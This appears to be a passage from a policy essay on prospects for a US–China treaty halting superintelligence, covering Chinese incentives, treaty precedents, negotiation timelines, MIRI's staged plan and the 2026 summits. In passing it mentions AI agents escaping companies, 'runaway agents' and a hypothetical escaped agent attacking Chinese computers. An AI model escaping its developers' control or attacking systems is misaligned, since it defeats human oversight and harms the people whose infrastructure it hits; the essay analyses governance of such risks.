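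If China mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, it would lose little from a ban on superintelligence, which it wasn't trying to build. But its leaders would also have little reason to let American inspectors into their data centres to prevent something they consider speculative. The draft treaty's limits would also hurt China by restricting more than superintelligence. The training cap is too low for another DeepSeek-R1, and China's economic plans depend on general-purpose models at least that good.

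If China isn't racing, the claim that America can't slow down because China won't is much less convincing, and a pause by the United States alone might be safer than MIRI thinks. But a country can follow closely without racing. In May, the US government put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the best American ones, according to The Standard. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies that kept making ordinary improvements would pass them in about a year, whatever China's government had intended.

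### A freeze, seen from second place

Being behind gives China a reason to want a halt. If Aschenbrenner is right that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, then coming second would be terrible, and a treaty would stop the leader before it gained that power. In the two-country example, if China's chance of winning is 25% instead of 50% and a halt is still worth 80 to both sides, China would want a halt even if superintelligence were perfectly safe. The United States would prefer to race at any risk below about 6%.

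But a freeze would also preserve the gap. If that cut the halt's value to China to 50, China too would prefer a race at any risk below about 9%. Chinese analysts clearly have this in mind. *Global Times* quoted Liang Huaixin, a national security researcher, as saying that Amodei's demands expose a desire to preserve America's advantage. Lian Jye Su of Omdia, a technology research firm, told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International. Su called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. Both were talking about a slowdown designed in San Francisco. A treaty that gave China an equal vote would be a different offer, but the worry about the gap would remain.

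The restrictions on research may be the least attractive part of MIRI's draft for China. Yang admits that China still depends on foreigners for high-end training chips, and hopes this pressure will push its engineers towards new designs that need much less computing. The draft would ban much of that work. A country with few chips has to catch up through efficiency, so a halt on efficiency research would stop China from catching up while America kept its chips.

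A list of approved models could make the bargain fairer. If the list stopped at the level of the best Chinese models, most of the American lead in usable AI would disappear on the day the treaty took effect. That would make the treaty much easier for Beijing to accept and much harder for Washington to accept.

American export controls make all of this more difficult. The United States still bars Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argues that three successive administrations have differed in emphasis but shared the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI. To Beijing, a plan to track all AI chips and deny them to countries that won't cooperate looks a lot like the existing export controls with inspections added. Amodei made matters worse by asking for both Chinese cooperation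 and continued export controls in the same essay.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Thorbecke proposes keeping talks about AI risks separate from the rest of the economic contest. That would be sensible for a hotline, but it is hardly possible for a halt, because a halt would control chips, which are part of that contest.

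Washington could instead offer to relax its chip export controls in return for China's agreement to a halt. Under a verified halt, chips in monitored data centres couldn't train frontier models, so selling them would be less risky. But if the treaty later collapsed, China would still have the chips. The offer may also appeal to Beijing less than Americans expect. Lizzi Lee notes that when Washington opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing held up purchases while officials argued over whether they would deepen China's dependence on American technology. The security hawks among them would presumably dislike a treaty that left China permanently reliant on American goodwill.

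Chinese experts also doubt that the Americans would comply. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a June analysis from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says that developers could train models covertly in private data centres and that no accepted method of verification exists. It points to the Pentagon's agreements with eight technology firms to use their AI on classified networks, where outsiders can't see it. It also predicts that AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated. The analysis responds to Anthropic's call for an agreement between laboratories, and it says little about tracking chips, the most promising part of MIRI's plan. But it raises the same concern about secret American projects that Washington has about secret Chinese ones.

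### China's record on agreements

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations states the pessimistic view most directly. In a passage quoted by The Standard, he calls China's "willingness to make and abide by robust international commitments on AI safety" low, though he thinks long-term safety will require cooperation. China's record of making commitments differs from its record of keeping them.

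China has often refused to commit to limits while it was behind. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud to protect their monopoly, and tested its first bomb the following year. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, two months after what it said was its last test, though neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

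The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. Beijing still declines to negotiate limits while the American and Russian stockpiles are several times larger. In 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan, so an unrelated dispute can halt even talks that both sides want. If China treats AI the same way, it will want to catch up before signing a halt, and by then superintelligence might already exist.

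China's record of keeping agreements is mixed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start and has accepted hundreds of inspections under it. In 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. That agreement had no inspectors, and it concerned software, which is easy to steal and easy to deny stealing.

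The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, may be the most instructive case. It gave developing countries a ten-year grace period and money to help them comply, and China joined in 1991. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were apparently still making CFC-11 illegally. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

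That history gives both sides some support. China joined an agreement that made allowances for countries that were behind, and it enforced the rules at home when others produced evidence of cheating. Its government has even more control over AI companies, and according to ChinaTalk, its regulators were considering in July whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. But the factories cheated for about five years before anyone noticed, and scientists caught them by measuring gases that drifted across the sea to Korea and Japan. Hidden chips release nothing that foreign instruments could detect from that distance, and under MIRI's draft, Beijing could refuse to let inspectors come closer.

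## Can a treaty be concluded in the time the forecasts leave?

If superintelligence is close, governments have more reason to agree on a halt but less time to do it, and the two effects partly cancel out. Suppose again that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any moment, with an average wait of *T* years, and that a treaty takes *L* years from the first talks to entry into force. Starting the talks a year late then matters only if superintelligence arrives between year *L* and year *L* + 1, which has a probability of e^(−*L*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−1/*T*)).

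For a treaty that takes two years, this comes to about 15% if the average wait is three years, 8% if it is ten and 3% if it is thirty. For a treaty that takes five years, the figures are about 5%, 6% and 3%. In that case, someone who expects superintelligence in about three years has slightly less reason to start negotiating now than someone who expects it in ten, because with a three-year wait the treaty would probably come too late even if talks started now. The case for starting at once is strongest when the average wait is about as long as the negotiations, so the length of the negotiations matters a lot.

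### How long earlier treaties took

The last column below shows when each treaty would have come into force if its talks had begun in December 2026.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Time taken | Same pace from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years | January 2029 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4½ years | Mid-2031 |
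| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years | Late 2031 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years | Mid-2033 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years | About 2044 |

Counting from these starting dates understates how long the treaties took. Governments began negotiating a general convention on the ozone layer in 1982, before they turned to the Montreal Protocol. Ireland first proposed stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and diplomats in Geneva were discussing chemical weapons by the late 1960s.

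MIRI wants a halt before AI can automate AI research, and Scher and colleagues cite expert forecasts of that milestone with medians from 2028 to 2033. None of these five treaties would have been ready by 2028, but four would have been ready by mid-2033, the missile treaty only just. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, all five would be too late.

The fast treaties were fast for different reasons. A handful of companies made the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted, and DuPont, the largest, expected to sell substitutes. The first version also cut the main chemicals by only half, and governments tightened it later. The final talks on the test ban took less than two weeks because the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors on each other's territory. Only three governments then had to ratify it, so it came into force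 two months after they signed.

The missile treaty is the closest match for a halt, since it had two parties and intrusive inspections. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in 1983 and returned in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The treaty then took a little over three years to enter into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow partly because it opened civilian factories to inspection and needed 65 countries to ratify it.

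A halt would share some of these advantages. It could begin with two countries, and few companies make the chips. MIRI has already written a text for leaders to adopt quickly, although drafting is rarely the slow part. But a halt would need inspections, which the test ban left out, and nobody has a substitute for superintelligence to sell. If the United States joined by treaty, 67 senators would have to agree. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, three years after President Clinton signed it.

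The testing moratorium that preceded the test ban is a better precedent for speed. In late 1958, as their talks began, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The moratorium lasted almost three years, but it was fragile. France, which wasn't part of it, tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The moratorium was also easier to check than a halt on AI would be, because instruments abroad could detect most large tests. Still, it suggests that governments can stop first and write the treaty afterwards.

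### MIRI's stages

MIRI doesn't expect governments to go straight to a treaty. Scher and colleagues present six stages as one hypothetical path, not as a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration renouncing some uses of AI and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would also begin tracking chips and funding research on verification. In the second stage, senior officials would get secure lines to each other. The two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the hardware and the locations of data centres, and would warn each other before large training runs.

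In the third stage they would negotiate the actual limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing. The treaty would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving alignment and the other problems, and then building superintelligence safely.

There is a good argument for working up to a treaty like this. A government that has compared two of the other side's yearly reports with what its own spies have found knows something about whether the other side lies. Otherwise it would have to learn that after signing, when a mistake is much more dangerous.

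The stages have no dates. Suppose governments start now and never stall, the first two stages take a year each, which is about the least that yearly reports allow, and the rest take as long as the missile treaty did after the Soviet delegation returned. Governments would then just be finishing the first stage at the end of 2027, and the halt would begin in early 2032, late in the range of 2028 to 2033.

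The order of the stages is a more serious problem, because nothing in the first two slows AI down. A government could sign the declaration, count its chips, file its reports, give notice of a huge training run and then carry it out. The limits apply only from the fourth stage. By then AI might be doing most AI research, in which case inspectors would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained.

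Scher and colleagues chose gradual steps because they saw no political will for anything stronger, which was reasonable in 2025. On a shorter timeline, it would make more sense to impose one limit earlier. The two leaders could, for instance, declare that neither country will train a model larger than today's largest while they negotiate. Each would have to check the other's compliance with satellites and spies, but the largest training runs are the hardest to hide. The declaration would have the weaknesses of the 1958 moratorium, but it would do more to prevent superintelligence than several years of confidence-building.

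A government can do some of the preparation alone. Scher and colleagues list steps it could begin today, such as mapping the world's data centres, learning how smugglers move chips, developing controls that can be built into chips, and setting up an official team to assess models. They also ask governments not to build covert data centres, because these would make any later agreement much harder. All of this would shorten the later stages.

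### Three summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for mid-December. Xi said in Washington that two presidential visits in under half a year were unprecedented in the countries' relations, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. For a treaty that starts with two countries, this is about as much contact between their leaders as one could hope for.

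The two governments' records of the first summit, held in Beijing in May, don't match. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef, soybeans, rare earths and Iran, but doesn't mention AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, said the leaders had agreed to begin a dialogue on AI between the governments. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" and, when asked which guardrails, said "standard" ones (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*).

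A halt would require both governments to say publicly that they face a common danger. Only one of them mentioned the subject in its official account of the Beijing meeting.

The Chinese and US records of Xi's September visit to Washington largely agree this time. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced both. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident.

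The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The name therefore isn't evidence that the two governments are discussing superintelligence in MIRI's sense. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese release uses "artificial intelligence".

In MIRI's scheme, the dialogue belongs to the first stage and the channel is a small part of the second. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese computers, a quick call over the channel might stop Beijing from treating it as an American attack. But a halt depends on information about chips, data centres and training runs, which neither government promised to share. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there were no major breakthroughs, though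 analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The American side also set a limit on where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. That seems to rule out PauseAI's proposed agency of all UN members. It is a little less clear that his statement rules out MIRI's design, in which the United States would hold a veto and negotiate mainly with one other country. An administration that dislikes international bodies might find a bargain between two presidents easier to accept, but it would still have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

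According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi used the November meeting in Shenzhen to call for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's summary of Trump's remarks covers Taiwan and the general relationship, but not AI. It also doesn't mention whether the November round of the dialogue had taken place.

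Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he also said on the visit that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI. He can hold both positions if the guardrails are few and concern only two countries. The only guardrail anyone has described is that humans must be involved in any major military action, which came from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He added that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

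That is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, and it fits the first of MIRI's stages, in which governments renounce certain uses. But it limits how armies use AI, not how capable AI becomes, so both countries could comply fully and still build superintelligence without delay. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead over China. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had again tightened its restrictions on chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think those restrictions threaten the improvement in relations.

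After six months the two governments had a dialogue, a promised channel and a principle about military decisions. That is most of a first stage, and six months is not slow. But Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The next talks, the first under Trump, did not come until September 2026 (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). A treaty that took four or five years would have to survive at least one more American presidential election.

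### Parliaments and polls

Some legislators have moved further than presidents, but they are a small minority. ControlAI counts over 125 supporters in the British Parliament, which is an achievement for a small campaign but amounts to only about one in eleven members across the two houses. In Canada the figure is about one in fifteen. The September letter to the British prime minister had 70 signatures, and the government turned it down. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would have to pass both houses of Congress and then get Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

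A national ban might still help secure a treaty. Congress could, for example, pass a law that would stop large training runs in the United States as soon as China accepted the same limit and the accompanying inspections. The Chinese government would then know what it was being offered, and the Senate would already have debated the terms before voting on a treaty. No campaign has made this its main demand.

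Other governments seem to have different priorities. The organisers of a multilateral meeting on AI in the summer of 2026 collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, most kinds of contributor ranked safety first, but governments were the only group to put building up their own capacity first. Many governments are more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. MIRI may be right that other countries will follow if Washington and Beijing lead, but there is little sign of them pushing the two to act.

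The public is much more favourable. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with the Statement on Superintelligence. A sample of that size has a random error of about two percentage points. In the poll, 64% thought superintelligence should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Hardin also reports 73% support for robust regulation.

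The question's wording matters more than the error. The 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban, and it's hard to object to waiting until something is proven safe. The question left out foreign inspectors, worse chatbots, and what to do if China refused. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent, presumably including people who weren't sure.

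Other polls point the same way. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. That question comes closer to asking about a ban. Campaigners commissioned both polls, but in a Gallup survey of 3,128 Americans the same year, an even larger majority, about 80%, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Slower development is the mildest sacrifice a halt would require, so the survey doesn't show how many people would accept the others.

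Support would probably fall if pollsters described an actual treaty, with its inspections, restrictions on research and possible use of force, though it could fall a long way and still be a majority. A bigger weakness of the polls is that people can tell a pollster they want something without letting it affect their vote. In Britain, 60% support a ban, but the government won't support one.

### Would a shock be enough?

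Many advocates expect the politics to change suddenly, after an accident or a warning that nobody can ignore. There are precedents. The test ban came into force a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 helped produce the Montreal Protocol.

Chernobyl is the most useful comparison because it shows which kinds of agreement governments can reach quickly. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October a convention that obliged countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents was in force. A convention on reactor safety took until 1996, and it had no penalties. Agreeing to report accidents requires little of governments, since nobody has to shut anything down. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents is this kind of notification agreement.

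September 2026 offered a small example of how quickly alarm can lead to political action. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a wave of public concern that AI might destroy humanity. By mid-month, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Within weeks, Amodei had called for a slowdown, the British lawmakers had sent their letter, Sanders had announced the bill, and the summit had agreed on the channel.

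But the alarm did little to create the channel. The Star reported that American officials were already considering a new line of communication on AI before the Beijing summit in May, after Anthropic's announcement about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. By 21 July, the two governments were planning talks for September, before the public learned about OpenAI's runaway agents and well before the resignation. The summit produced roughly what officials had been preparing for months.

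Trump's position hardly changed either. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), published around the time of the summit, reported that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Two months later he was still rejecting global rules. The alarm had little effect on the two people who could order a halt, though it moved company executives and some legislators, who can propose one.

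This was a weak shock, because a resignation is a warning from one person and nobody died. Governments might react differently to an AI system that shut down a country's hospitals, but they might still not halt development. If the system came from a rival, or if people blamed one careless company, the obvious responses would be sanctions, better defences and a bigger national programme. A shock leads to a halt only if leaders conclude that nobody, including themselves, could have controlled the system.

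Timing is the other difficulty. MIRI thinks the clearest warnings may come only months before superintelligence, or that the first clear one may be fatal. The test ban took a year after the missile crisis, even though its negotiators had already been talking for four years and knew exactly which clause to drop. Governments that started from nothing after an AI disaster would be unlikely to move faster. The modest steps of 2026 may therefore matter more as preparation than for what they achieve directly, because officials who already know each other and have tested a few ways of checking chips could act on a shock when it came.
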